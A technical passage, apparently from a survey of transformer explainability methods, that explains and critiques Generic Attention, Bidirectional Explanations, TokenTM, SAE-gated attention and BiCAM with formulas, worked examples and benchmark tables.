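The relevance pass needs corrections at residual connections and at the product $AV$. If a residual connection adds 1,001 and −1,000, the usual rule splits a relevance of 1 into 1,001 and −1,000, which still add up to 1 but are each far larger than the relevance being split. In $AV$, the rule gives the full relevance to each factor, so the total doubles. Transformer Attribution therefore rescales the two branches so that they add up to the incoming relevance, with shares proportional to the absolute value of each branch's total. In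 the residual example, each branch receives about half.

In the paper's test on ViT-Base, the pixels of ImageNet photographs were masked from most to least relevant, and each method was scored by the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Transformer Attribution scored 17.03, rollout 20.05 and the last block's raw attention 23.99. A version of Transformer Attribution that used only the last block scored 18.01, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from the weighting inside a block, and combining the blocks added about one point.

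### How GA computes its scores

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) replaced the relevance pass with the attention weight itself. Later papers also call the method GAE or TransMM.

GA runs the model once and stores the attention maps, then runs one backward pass from the chosen class's output to get their gradients. It keeps a relevance map $R$ with one row and one column per token, in which entry $(i, j)$ records how much token $i$ has received from input token $j$. At the start $R$ is the identity matrix, because each token contains only itself. For each block, from first to last, GA computes a weighted attention map and updates $R$:

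$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\bigr], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

For each token, the product $\bar{A}R$ sums the relevance already accumulated by the tokens it attends to, weighted by $\bar{A}$. Adding this product to the old $R$ accounts for the residual connection. After the last block, the [CLS] row of $R$ contains the attribution scores.

In this example, a block has two heads, and [CLS] attends to itself and to two words, $a$ and $b$. The table shows the [CLS] row of each head.

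| | [CLS] | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, head 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attention, head 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gradient, head 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient, head 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Product, head 1 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Product, head 2 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| GA (negatives set to zero, then averaged) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

With averaged attention, $a$ and $b$ both score 0.4. With GA, $a$ scores 0.16 and $b$ scores 0, because attending to $b$ lowers the output in both heads. If this is the first block, the [CLS] row of $R$ becomes (1, 0.16, 0).

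The next block also has to account for mixing. Suppose that $b$ drew on $a$ in the first block, so that its row of $R$ is now (0, 0.3, 1), while the row of $a$ is still (0, 1, 0). If the [CLS] row of the second block's $\bar{A}$ is (0, 0.1, 0.2), the new [CLS] row of $R$ is

$$(1, 0.16, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1, 0) + 0.2\,(0, 0.3, 1) = (1, 0.32, 0.2)$$

Word $a$ gains 0.1 directly and 0.06 through $b$.

Chefer and colleagues weight the heads by gradients because earlier research had found that heads differ in importance, so a plain average distorts the map. They set negative products to zero before averaging so that heads can't cancel each other out. A word with a product of 0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another therefore scores 0.15, although its two effects sum to zero. Other methods restore the negative scores.

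In the one-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight $\alpha_t$ is $w \cdot v_t$. The product of the weight and this gradient is $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$, the token's true contribution. With a single head, GA therefore gives every supporting token exactly the right score. In a deep network, the product only estimates the weight's contribution. It also treats each weight as free to change alone, which softmax does not allow.

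### Images and text together

GA can also explain models that combine two kinds of input, for which Transformer Attribution had no rules. For example, LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures, has separate streams for words and image regions. It connects them by co-attention, where the queries come from one stream and the keys and values from the other.

GA keeps four relevance maps for such a model. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ record what text tokens received from text and image tokens from image, and both start as the identity. $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ record what each stream received from the other, and they start at zero. Write $q$ for the stream that supplies the queries and $k$ for the other one. A self-attention layer in stream $q$ updates two maps:

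$$R^{qq} \leftarrow R^{qq} + \bar{A}R^{qq}, \qquad R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + \bar{A}R^{qk}$$

The second update is necessary because the tokens of $q$ may already hold information from $k$, which self-attention then passes around. A co-attention layer uses the rules

$$R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + (\bar{R}^{qq})^{T}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{kk}, \qquad R^{qq} \leftarrow R^{qq} + \bar{A}R^{kq}$$

The bars on $\bar{R}^{qq}$ and $\bar{R}^{kk}$ stand for a row normalisation. GA subtracts the identity from the map, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity back. Gradients are usually small, so without this step a token's relevance to itself would far outweigh everything it received from others. Chefer and colleagues wanted a token's own content and the content it gathered to count equally. In the row (1.01, 0.03), for example, attention contributed (0.01, 0.03). Normalising that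 part gives (0.25, 0.75), and adding the identity back gives (1.25, 0.75).

LXMERT's [CLS] token belongs to the text stream, so its row in $R^{tt}$ scores the words and its row in $R^{ti}$ scores the image regions. VisualBERT, another model for the same task, puts words and image regions into one sequence and uses only self-attention, so the basic rule is enough.

An encoder-decoder model needs three maps: $R^{ee}$ for the encoder, $R^{dd}$ for the decoder, and $R^{de}$ for what the decoder received from the encoder. There is no fourth map because the encoder receives nothing from the decoder. In DETR, an object detector, the encoder processes the image, and each decoder token is a query that can become one detected object. To explain detected object $j$, GA uses row $j$ of $R^{de}$.

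Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, object that the first co-attention rule has no justification. If a word attends to an image region that already holds a mixture of regions, $\bar{A}R^{kk}$ is enough to trace the word back to the original regions. The extra factor $(\bar{R}^{qq})^T$ also credits the word with regions that other words attended to, if those words had drawn on it earlier. Cui and colleagues replace the rule with

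$$R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + \bar{A}R^{kk}$$

and drop the normalisation. With negative gradients set to zero, the rest of their method works out the same as GA.

### Deletion tests

Chefer and colleagues tested GA on LXMERT and VisualBERT with 10,000 random examples from a visual question answering dataset. They removed either the image tokens or the question tokens in order of score and measured the model's accuracy. They also repeated the ViT-Base test, which masks pixels of ImageNet photographs. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve. A higher area is better if the least relevant parts are removed first, and worse if the most relevant are.

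| Model and input | Removed first | GA | Transformer Attribution | Raw attention | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image | least relevant | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 | 60.08 | 58.64 |
| LXMERT, image | most relevant | 51.10 | 52.75 | 54.17 | 59.21 | 57.23 |
| LXMERT, text | least relevant | 48.70 | 48.24 | 38.32 | 37.99 | 32.05 |
| LXMERT, text | most relevant | 21.61 | 21.68 | 32.56 | 34.14 | 39.29 |
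| VisualBERT, image | least relevant | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.68 | 65.89 | 67.44 |
| VisualBERT, image | most relevant | 49.90 | 49.39 | 50.85 | 63.00 | 58.41 |
| VisualBERT, text | least relevant | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.99 | 44.31 | 40.93 |
| VisualBERT, text | most relevant | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.52 | 41.45 | 40.77 |
| ViT-Base | least relevant | 54.61 | 54.16 | 45.55 | 41.52 | 53.10 |
| ViT-Base | most relevant | 17.32 | 17.03 | 23.99 | 34.06 | 20.05 |

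GA and Transformer Attribution are nearly tied on ViT-Base, where each leads in one direction. GA has a clearer lead on VisualBERT's text and LXMERT's images. However, Transformer Attribution was at a disadvantage in the LXMERT image test. It had no rule for co-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted it by using only the last co-attention map.

In a repeat of the LXMERT tests, putting the relevance scores back into GA lowered the area for images with the least relevant regions removed first from 63.24 to 62.41, and changed the other three areas by less than half a point. This is good evidence that the relevance pass was unnecessary in these models. Dropping it saves a lot of work, because LRP needs its own implementation of every layer, while GA needs only the attention maps and their gradients.

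The row normalisation had a mixed effect on LXMERT's images. Without it, the area for removing the least relevant regions first fell from 63.24 to 62.49, which is worse, but the area for removing the most relevant first fell from 51.10 to 50.60, which is better.

The comparison includes few of the older explainers. Chefer and colleagues tested the methods in the table and a partial form of LRP that uses only the last attention layer, but not LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The earlier *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* left out perturbation and Shapley methods because they were too slow for tests of this size. It also said that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad give similar maps for every class in practice, but did not include them in its deletion tests.

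The Grad-CAM in the table is also an adaptation, which treats the heads of the last attention layer as feature maps. It gives each head a single weight, whereas GA weights every attention entry separately and uses all the layers. The original tests therefore show that GA beat raw attention, rollout and this version of Grad-CAM, but not how it compares with most older explainers.

### Masks from an object detector

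GA's largest reported advantage is on DETR. Chefer and colleagues ran DETR on the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO, a dataset with hand-drawn outlines of objects, and kept the detections with a probability above 50%. They turned each heat map into a mask with Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best splits the values into two groups, and compared the masks with those outlines. GA had an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout.

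These scores depend on a lenient criterion. A mask normally counts as correct if its overlap with the true outline is at least half of the total area the two cover. Chefer and colleagues lowered this threshold to a fifth and left out small objects. They report that with a stricter threshold, the other methods were only slightly better than chance, while GA was two to three times better than chance. The test also measures agreement with human outlines, so a faithful map could fail it by highlighting only the part of an object that DETR relied on.

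As in the LXMERT image test, the adapted Transformer Attribution used only the last map that links the decoder to the encoder. When Chefer and colleagues simplified GA to just add up these maps over the decoder's layers, its precision was still 11.5, so much of GA's lead over Transformer Attribution's 7.2 probably comes from using all the decoder's layers. Removing only the row normalisation from GA gave a precision of 11.7.

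Cui and colleagues repeated this experiment with their simpler rule and then changed the threshold. They tried two versions of their method, one that sets negative gradients to zero and one that uses the absolute values of the gradients. They also tried the first version with an added step that serves the same purpose as GA's normalisation. The table gives average precision.

| Threshold for the mask | GA | Cui and colleagues, positive gradients | Same with normalisation added | Cui and colleagues, absolute gradients |
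|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otsu's | 13.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 times Otsu's | 7.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 9.1 |

Normalisation helps at one threshold and hurts at the other, so the ranking depends on the threshold, which has nothing to do with DETR. Cui and colleagues regard the normalisation as noise that happens to suit Otsu's method. But they chose a threshold of 0.3 because the resulting masks looked most like the heat maps, and they concede that deletion tests on LXMERT do not fully support the advantage they claim. Their case for greater accuracy relies mainly on maps that highlight less background, such as one for an oven that no longer highlights the pizza, but such maps are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

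### What the weighted maps leave out

GA uses the value vectors only through the gradient. When it updates $R$, it gives the residual connection a fixed weight of 1, regardless of how long the token's old vector is compared with what attention adds. It also has no step for the feed-forward layer. The results for GlobEnc suggest that the fixed weight could matter, since using the residual's actual share greatly changed the scores there.

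*Token Transformation Matters* keeps GA's formula and changes what it multiplies. Let $e_j$ be token $j$'s vector before a block's attention and $\tilde{e}_j$ the vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it. TokenTM multiplies column $j$ of the attention map by

$$W_j = \frac{\lVert \tilde{e}_j \rVert}{\lVert e_j \rVert} \cdot \frac{\exp(\cos(e_j, \tilde{e}_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(e_k, \tilde{e}_k))}$$

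The first factor compares the lengths of the two vectors. If a background patch shrinks from length 10 to length 2, its attention counts for a fifth as much. The second factor gives more weight to tokens that keep their direction, and the exponential keeps it positive. The update for the feed-forward layer is similar but doesn't use attention, and $R$ starts with the lengths of the input tokens on its diagonal instead of ones. TokenTM still uses GA's gradient and sets negative contributions to zero.

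Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, raise a more basic objection to how GA combines blocks. They point out that GA's updates are equivalent to weighting each attention map by its positive gradient and then running rollout. They study this in a tiny model with [CLS], two patches and three attention layers, each with one head and a residual connection. The model's output is 0.0955. When they add the residual's identity matrix to each layer's attention map and multiply every entry by its gradient, the entries of each weighted map sum to 0.0955, so each layer's map alone accounts for the whole output. An early layer's gradient already includes everything the later layers do with its result, so multiplying the weighted maps together counts those later effects again.

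The model is linear, so we can calculate the two patches' exact contributions, which are 0.044 and 0.052. GA's rules give 0.048 and 0.051, so the order is right and the sizes are slightly off. Nearly all of each GA score comes from adding up the [CLS] rows of the three weighted maps. Products of maps from different layers supply only 2% to 3%, because the numbers being multiplied are small.

This is a problem because GA multiplies maps to trace mixed tokens back to the input. When the products are negligible, GA credits each position with the information it holds in a late layer, including information that came from other positions. The balance between products and single maps also depends on the scale of the output. If the tiny model's output were 100 times larger, the products of two maps would outweigh the single maps, although the patches' relative contributions would be the same.

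Cui and Fan also object that GA uses gradients only at the actual input. It therefore fails where the output has levelled off, as gradient saliency does, and violates the sensitivity axiom, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. They argue that one cannot simply apply Integrated Gradients to the attention maps instead, because the model computes those maps from the token vectors, so the two cannot vary independently. Their proposal, Cumulative Asset Holdings, combines attention with the token vectors and borrows from the economics of zero-sum games.

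They recommend rechecking work that relies on GA. Their examples include explaining predictions of cancer from ultrasound, finding duplicated or missing stretches of DNA, and detecting depression from speech.

### Gating attention with learned features

In a TU Wien thesis, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) tries to improve GA with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the thesis, the vector has 768 numbers and the dictionary has 49,152 features, most of them inactive for any one patch. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as fur, faces or watermarks.

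For patch $t$, let $x_t$ be its vector in some block, $f_t$ the activations of its features, $D$ the dictionary that turns features back into a vector, and $g_t$ the gradient of the class's logit with respect to $x_t$. The method multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_k f_{t,k}\,(D^{T}g_t)_k$$

It then compares $s_t$ with the median over all patches and converts the difference into a gate. A patch at the median gets a gate of 1. With the setting used for ImageNet, the other gates range from 0.1 to 10. In three chosen blocks, the method multiplies each patch's column of GA's weighted attention map $\bar{A}$ by that patch's gate. The rest of GA is unchanged.

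Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with settings chosen on separate validation images. A better explanation has a lower deletion area, a higher faithfulness correlation and a higher SaCo score. Faithfulness correlation compares the summed scores of random sets of 20 patches with the change in the logit when those patches are replaced. SaCo removes groups of patches separately and checks whether groups with higher scores have larger effects. As a control, Šula shuffled the dictionary so that features no longer matched their directions.

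| Dataset | Method | Deletion area | Faithfulness correlation | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | GA | 93.17 | 0.309 | 0.459 |
| | GA with gates | 83.06 | 0.442 | 0.507 |
| | Shuffled control | 96.66 | 0.319 | 0.434 |
| Endoscopy | GA | 94.50 | 0.479 | 0.504 |
| | GA with gates | 92.82 | 0.525 | 0.656 |
| | Shuffled control | 95.44 | 0.480 | 0.567 |
| ImageNet | GA | 8.83 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
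| | GA with gates | 8.52 | 0.358 | 0.337 |
| | Shuffled control | 9.70 | 0.250 | 0.242 |

The gates improved all nine results, though the change in deletion area on endoscopy images was not statistically significant. But they also removed the bird from some maps of vultures and bald eagles, because a feature for feathers and animal skin usually lowered a patch's score. A fur feature removed a giant panda from its map in the same way.

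Šula concludes that the improvement requires features with meaning, because the shuffled dictionary did much worse. The formula for $s_t$ suggests a simpler explanation. Adding up over all the features gives

$$s_t = (Df_t)\cdot g_t \approx x_t \cdot g_t$$

because the autoencoder is trained to make $Df_t$ close to $x_t$, apart from a constant offset. The individual features drop out, and what remains is approximately gradient times input, applied to the patch's vector inside the network. Shuffling the dictionary destroys this equality as well as the meaning of the features, so the control cannot tell the two explanations apart. Šula also tested feature activations alone and feature gradients alone, but not $x_t \cdot g_t$ itself. Much of the improvement might therefore be available without an autoencoder, by combining GA with one of the older explainers.

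## Bidirectional Explanations: combining a forward and a backward map

Bidirectional Explanations, or BT, combines attention maps with an older explainer, Integrated Gradients. It builds two maps and multiplies them at the end. One map traces attention forward through the blocks, and the other comes from gradients at the last block. GA instead multiplies attention by gradients inside every block. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed BT in *Beyond Intuition* because they thought earlier methods relied on ambiguous formulas whose errors could accumulate.

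"Bidirectional" refers to these two passes, one forward from the input and one back from the output. The word has an unrelated meaning in BERT's name, where it refers to reading text in both directions, and BT also works on images.

### Splitting the derivative

A classifier pools its tokens into one vector $p$ before it makes a prediction. In BERT and ViT, $p$ is the final [CLS] vector. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to an input token $x_i$ is

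$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}$$

Chen and colleagues call the factor $\partial p/\partial x_i$ attention perception, because it describes how the tokens form the pooled vector. They call $\partial f/\partial p$ reasoning feedback, because it describes how the output depends on that vector.

The equation is exact, but neither factor can be used directly as a token score. In ViT-Base, $p$ and $x_i$ each have 768 numbers, so $\partial p/\partial x_i$ contains about 590,000 derivatives for each token, which BT replaces with a single number. The other factor, $\partial f/\partial p$, is the same for every token, so BT instead uses the gradient with respect to the last attention map, which has a separate entry for each token. The chain rule therefore motivates BT's final formula but doesn't imply it.

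### The forward map

BT keeps a relevance map $R$ that starts as the identity and follows the same update as GA's, $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$, but it computes $\bar{A}$ differently. The head-wise variant, BT/H, gives each head $h$ a weight:

$$I_h = \mathrm{mean}\,\bigl|A_h^{T}\,\nabla A_h\bigr|, \qquad \bar{A} = \sum_h \frac{I_h}{\sum_{h'} I_{h'}}\,A_h$$

The mean runs over all entries of the matrix. A head gets a large weight if the output is sensitive to its attention, whether that attention raises or lowers the class's score.

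In the last block of a model that predicts from [CLS], only the [CLS] row of each attention map affects the output, so only that row has nonzero gradients. Because each attention row also sums to 1, $I_h$ is proportional to the sum of the absolute gradients in the [CLS] row, and the head's attention pattern has no effect on the head's weight.

The rows of $\bar{A}$ sum to 1 as well, because the head weights do. We can therefore rewrite the update as

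$$R + \bar{A}R = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}\right)R$$

This is attention rollout with a weighted average over the heads. The factor of 2 applies to every token, so it doesn't change their order. BT/H thus keeps rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which GlobEnc's measurements contradict for BERT.

But BT/H avoids one problem that Cui and Fan found in GA, whose balance between single maps and products of maps depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying the output by 100 would multiply all the gradients by 100 but leave BT/H's head weights unchanged.

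The token-wise variant, BT/T, uses no gradients in its forward map. It averages the heads equally and multiplies column $j$ of the result by

$$\frac{\lVert x_j W \rVert}{\lVert x_j \rVert}$$

where $x_j$ is token $j$'s vector at the start of the attention operation and $W$ combines the value and output matrices. TokenTM later used a similar ratio and added a factor for direction. Since nothing in BT/T's forward map depends on the chosen class, only the backward map can distinguish a "dog" explanation from a "cat" one.

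Chen and colleagues published their code in InterpretDL, a library of explainers. In the code for vision transformers, $x_j$ is the token's vector after layer normalisation, so the ratio doesn't compare what attention adds with the old vector that the residual connection carries past attention.

Both variants can skip early blocks. By default, InterpretDL starts at the fourth block for images and at the twelfth for text, so in a text model with 12 blocks, BT uses only the last attention map and leaves out the mixing of tokens in the first 11. A separate implementation, txv's *BeyondIntuition*, starts at the first block by default, so the two libraries' default settings can produce different BT maps for the same photograph and model.

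### The backward map

For reasoning feedback, BT runs the model on $m$ copies of the input, scaled in equal steps from zero to full strength. InterpretDL uses 20 copies and scales the pixels of an image or the embeddings of a text. With $\nabla A^{(L)}(\alpha_k x)$ for the gradient of the class's output with respect to the last attention map when the input is $\alpha_k x$, the backward map is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla A^{(L)}(\alpha_k x)\right)^{+}\right]$$

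BT averages each head's gradients over the copies, sets the negative averages to zero, and then averages over the heads.

Chen and colleagues describe this use of Integrated Gradients as a way to reduce noise. It also helps where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, but the average gradient along the path from 0 to 2 is ½.

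Which copies matter most depends on whether the method takes gradients of the probability or of the logit. InterpretDL supports both and uses the probability by default for images and the logit for text. In a model with two classes, the slope of the probability $q$ with respect to the difference between the two logits is $q(1-q)$, a factor that is absent when the method uses logits. This factor is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99. So if the method uses the probability and the classifier is already certain at half brightness, the brighter copies add little to the average, and the map mostly reflects the fainter ones.

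BT's backward map had already appeared in Transition Attention Maps, a 2021 method that InterpretDL also includes. That method multiplied accumulated attention by the same clipped average of the last attention map's gradients, but it averaged the heads equally and ignored the length of the token vectors. BT's main innovation is therefore its forward map, which weights the heads or the tokens.

### Multiplying the two maps

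The score of token $i$ is the product of its entries in the two [CLS] rows:

$$\phi_i = R_{\text{[CLS]},i}\;F_{\text{[CLS]},i}$$

Suppose that BT uses only the two-head block from the description of GA, and that the gradients are the same for all the scaled copies. The absolute gradients in the [CLS] row sum to 1.0 in head 1 and 0.3 in head 2, which gives head weights of about 0.77 and 0.23. The table rounds these to 0.75 and 0.25.

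| | [CLS] | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted attention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Forward row, with the identity added | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Backward row | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| BT/H score | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

GA gave $a$ almost the same score, 0.16, and also gave $b$ zero. For BT/T, suppose the transformation halves the length of $a$'s vector. Then $a$'s average attention falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and its score is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

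The two methods differ more when the heads behave differently. GA multiplies attention by its gradient within each head, while BT averages both over the heads first. If a token has an attention of 0.8 and a gradient of zero in one head, and an attention of zero and a gradient of 0.5 in a second, GA gives it zero, because neither head's attention to the token raised the output. With equal head weights, BT multiplies the average attention of 0.4 by the average gradient of 0.25 and gives the token 0.1.

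Mixing causes a further problem when BT uses several blocks. The forward row scores input tokens, traced back through the earlier blocks, but the backward row scores positions in the last block, which by then hold mixtures of tokens. In the example for attention rollout, "film" drew mostly on "dull" in the first block. If the last block's average gradient is positive at the position of "film" but negative at the position of "dull", BT gives "dull" a score of zero, even though its content raised the output through "film". GA weights $\bar{A}$ by the gradient before multiplying it by $R$, so it would still credit "dull" for that route.

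Some models have no [CLS] row to read. One type of ViT pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden patches, averages the final patch vectors instead. For these models, InterpretDL multiplies the full matrices $R$ and $F$ entry by entry and averages the patch rows.

### Why the scores have no fixed sum

BT borrows the averaged gradients of Integrated Gradients but loses that method's completeness, even before it sets any numbers to zero.

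In the example with the ReLU, the average gradient of ½ accounts for the whole change in output only after we multiply it by 2, the distance that $x$ travels from the baseline. For a quantity $y$ inside the network, such as an attention weight, the corresponding factor is the rate at which $y$ changes as the input grows. If the sum covers every unit $y$ in a layer through which all the information passes, then

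$$\sum_y \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = f(x) - f(x')$$

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) call each term of this sum the conductance of $y$. Without the factor $dy/d\alpha$, the term is what they call internal influence, which BT averages for each attention weight.

Leaving out the factor can reverse the sign. In one of their examples, a network computes $y = -x$ and then outputs $y$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, so the conductance of $y$ is −1, but its internal influence is +1. The same can happen with attention. If the attention from [CLS] to a patch falls as the image grows brighter, and the gradient for that attention is positive, the change lowers the output, but BT still gives the patch a positive score.

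Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the measures on 100 photographs, using a convolutional image classifier. They removed whole filters, each of which detects a particular pattern. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 photographs. When they chose filters by conductance, they had to remove an average of 3.7 to change the prediction, and more than ten for only 3 photographs.

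This result is evidence against using averaged gradients alone, but BT multiplies them by accumulated attention. BT may be closer to the gradient times the unit's activity, which did much better. Its correlation with the effect of removing single filters was 0.92, against 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues caution that this test favours the gradient product, because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient.

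In a second test, they used each measure to choose ten filters and trained a small classifier on those filters alone. Over four sets of image classes, accuracy was 82% with conductance, 76% with gradient times activity and 62% with internal influence. Multiplying by the activity helped here too, even though it does not restore completeness.

Restoring the missing factor would not be enough for BT, because information reaches the output through the value vectors and the residual connection as well as the last attention map. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) raises a related problem for methods that apply Integrated Gradients directly to an attention map. These methods need a reference point at which the map is neutral, but the other heads and the residual connections usually stay active there.

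BT scales the input instead, so attention and the token vectors change together as they would in a real run of the model. This avoids Cui and Fan's objection that the two can't vary independently. But even at zero input, softmax makes every attention row sum to 1, so the path doesn't start from zero attention.

Clipping and multiplication change the total further. If the output in the two-head example were exactly the sum of each attention weight times its gradient, it would be 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.12 = 0.10, with word $a$ contributing 0.32 and word $b$ contributing −0.22. BT's scores are 0.15 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so they don't add up to the output and they omit the evidence against the class. They can still rank the supporting tokens correctly, and a deletion test on those tokens depends only on their ranking.

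### Original tests and cost

Chen and colleagues tested BT for faithfulness on BERT, ViT, the larger ViT-L, a ViT pretrained as a masked autoencoder, and CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image. They report clear improvements over existing methods. These models cover text, images and both together, and two ways of pooling tokens, so the test is broader than one on a single classifier. The M4 benchmark later compared BT with LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

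BT takes far more computation than GA. In InterpretDL, BT needs 21 forward and 21 backward passes, one of each for the original input and for each of 20 scaled copies, while GA needs only one of each. One of BT's passes is redundant because the last copy is the original input at full strength. Integrated Gradients with 20 steps needs about as many passes as BT. Occlusion would need 197 forward passes to remove the 196 patches of a ViT image one at a time, but no backward passes.

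InterpretDL also computes GA differently from the original for ordinary image and text classifiers. It averages the attention maps and the gradients over the heads before multiplying them and removing negative values. In the two-head example, this lowers $a$'s score from 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

The change also lets heads cancel each other out. Chefer and colleagues had clipped early to prevent this. If two heads give a word the same attention weight but have gradients of 0.5 and −0.5, the library gives the word a score of zero, while the original method gives it a positive score. The library's version of GA for CLIP keeps the original order. Its GA versions for ordinary classifiers, like BT, skip the first three blocks for images and the first 11 for text by default. Running both methods with these defaults therefore compares BT with a modified GA.

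## Keeping evidence against the prediction

GA and BT both set negative values to zero, so their maps can't show what counted against the prediction. In the two-head example, word $b$ would score −0.11 without clipping. GA gives it 0, the same score as a word that has no effect on the prediction. If the class is "positive review" and $b$ is "dull", the map would not show that "dull" counted against that class.

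Clipping can even turn opposing evidence into support. If a word has a product of 0.05 in one head and −0.15 in the other, the average is −0.05, but GA replaces the −0.15 with zero before averaging and gives the word 0.025. Signed attribution avoids both problems by keeping the negative numbers, but those numbers are not always reliable.

### Why the original methods clip

Chefer and colleagues said little about this choice in GA, but wrote that they followed Transformer Attribution in removing negative contributions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* justifies keeping only positive products by their resemblance to "positive relevance", a reference to versions of LRP that pass on only positive contributions.

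Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, gave a better reason for discarding negative gradients. Their method multiplies attention by the positive part of its gradient, then sums the products over all blocks, heads and attending tokens. They found that in BERT, many attention weights close to zero had negative gradients. Each of these contributes little, but together they can outweigh the few large positive entries.

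To test this, they kept only the top-ranked words, 20% of each news article and 30% of each film review, and masked the rest. With clipping, BERT's F1 score was 0.921 on the news articles and 0.949 on the reviews, close to its scores on the full text. Without clipping, the scores were 0.778 and 0.743.

The problem is probably worst for methods that add up every row of the attention maps. For BERT-Base and a text of 128 tokens, Grad-SAM's score for one word is a sum of 18,432 entries, while a method that uses only the [CLS] rows adds up 144.

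### How BiCAM computes its map

BiCAM is a signed method for vision transformers that uses only the [CLS] rows. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, call its maps "bidirectional explanations", but they don't mean BT's forward and backward maps. They mean that one map shows both supportive and suppressive contributions. The score of patch $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_h \tilde\alpha^{\ell}_{h,i}\,\bigl(v^{\ell}_{h,i}\cdot g^{\ell}_h\bigr)$$

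Here $v^{\ell}_{h,i}$ is the patch's value vector in head $h$ of block $\ell$, and $g^{\ell}_h$ is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that head's output for [CLS]. The weight $\tilde\alpha$ is the attention from [CLS] to the patch, which BiCAM softens by dividing the softmax's inputs by a temperature of 2. The method needs one forward and one backward pass and never clips.

The product $v\cdot g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention weight, as $w \cdot v_t$ was in the one-layer model. Without the softening, BiCAM would therefore be GA's product of attention and gradient with the signs kept, summed over the [CLS] rows. In the two-head example, the softening changes head 1's attention from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to about (0.27, 0.46, 0.27). This changes the score of $a$ from 0.32 to 0.26 and the score of $b$ from −0.22 to −0.23. The softened scores no longer describe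 the attention weights that the model used.

BiCAM adds blocks together where GA multiplies them. This is sensible for signed scores, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose attending to $b$ lowers the output in the second block, with a weighted entry of −0.2. In the first block, $b$ drew on $a$, with an entry of −0.3 because this made $b$ more harmful to the class. An unclipped GA would multiply the two entries and credit $a$ with +0.06 for a route that lowered the output. BiCAM avoids this error, but it doesn't trace mixed tokens back to the input.

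### The choice of blocks and temperature

BiCAM uses the last two thirds of the blocks, or 8 of the 12 in ViT-Base. Su and Luo cite earlier research that found the information separating classes is concentrated in later blocks. They tried other settings on VOC, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects. In the table, IoU is the overlap between the map's mask and the object's outline, divided by the total area they cover. Faithfulness is the area under the curve when the least relevant patches are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first. Higher is better for both.

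| Blocks used | Temperature | IoU | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 8 (chosen) | 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 | 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 4 | 2 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 8 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| Last 8 | 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

The setting chosen for BiCAM has by far the best IoU, but using all the blocks or a higher temperature gives better faithfulness. Su and Luo thus tuned BiCAM to match object outlines, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

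### Results on ImageNet, VOC and COCO

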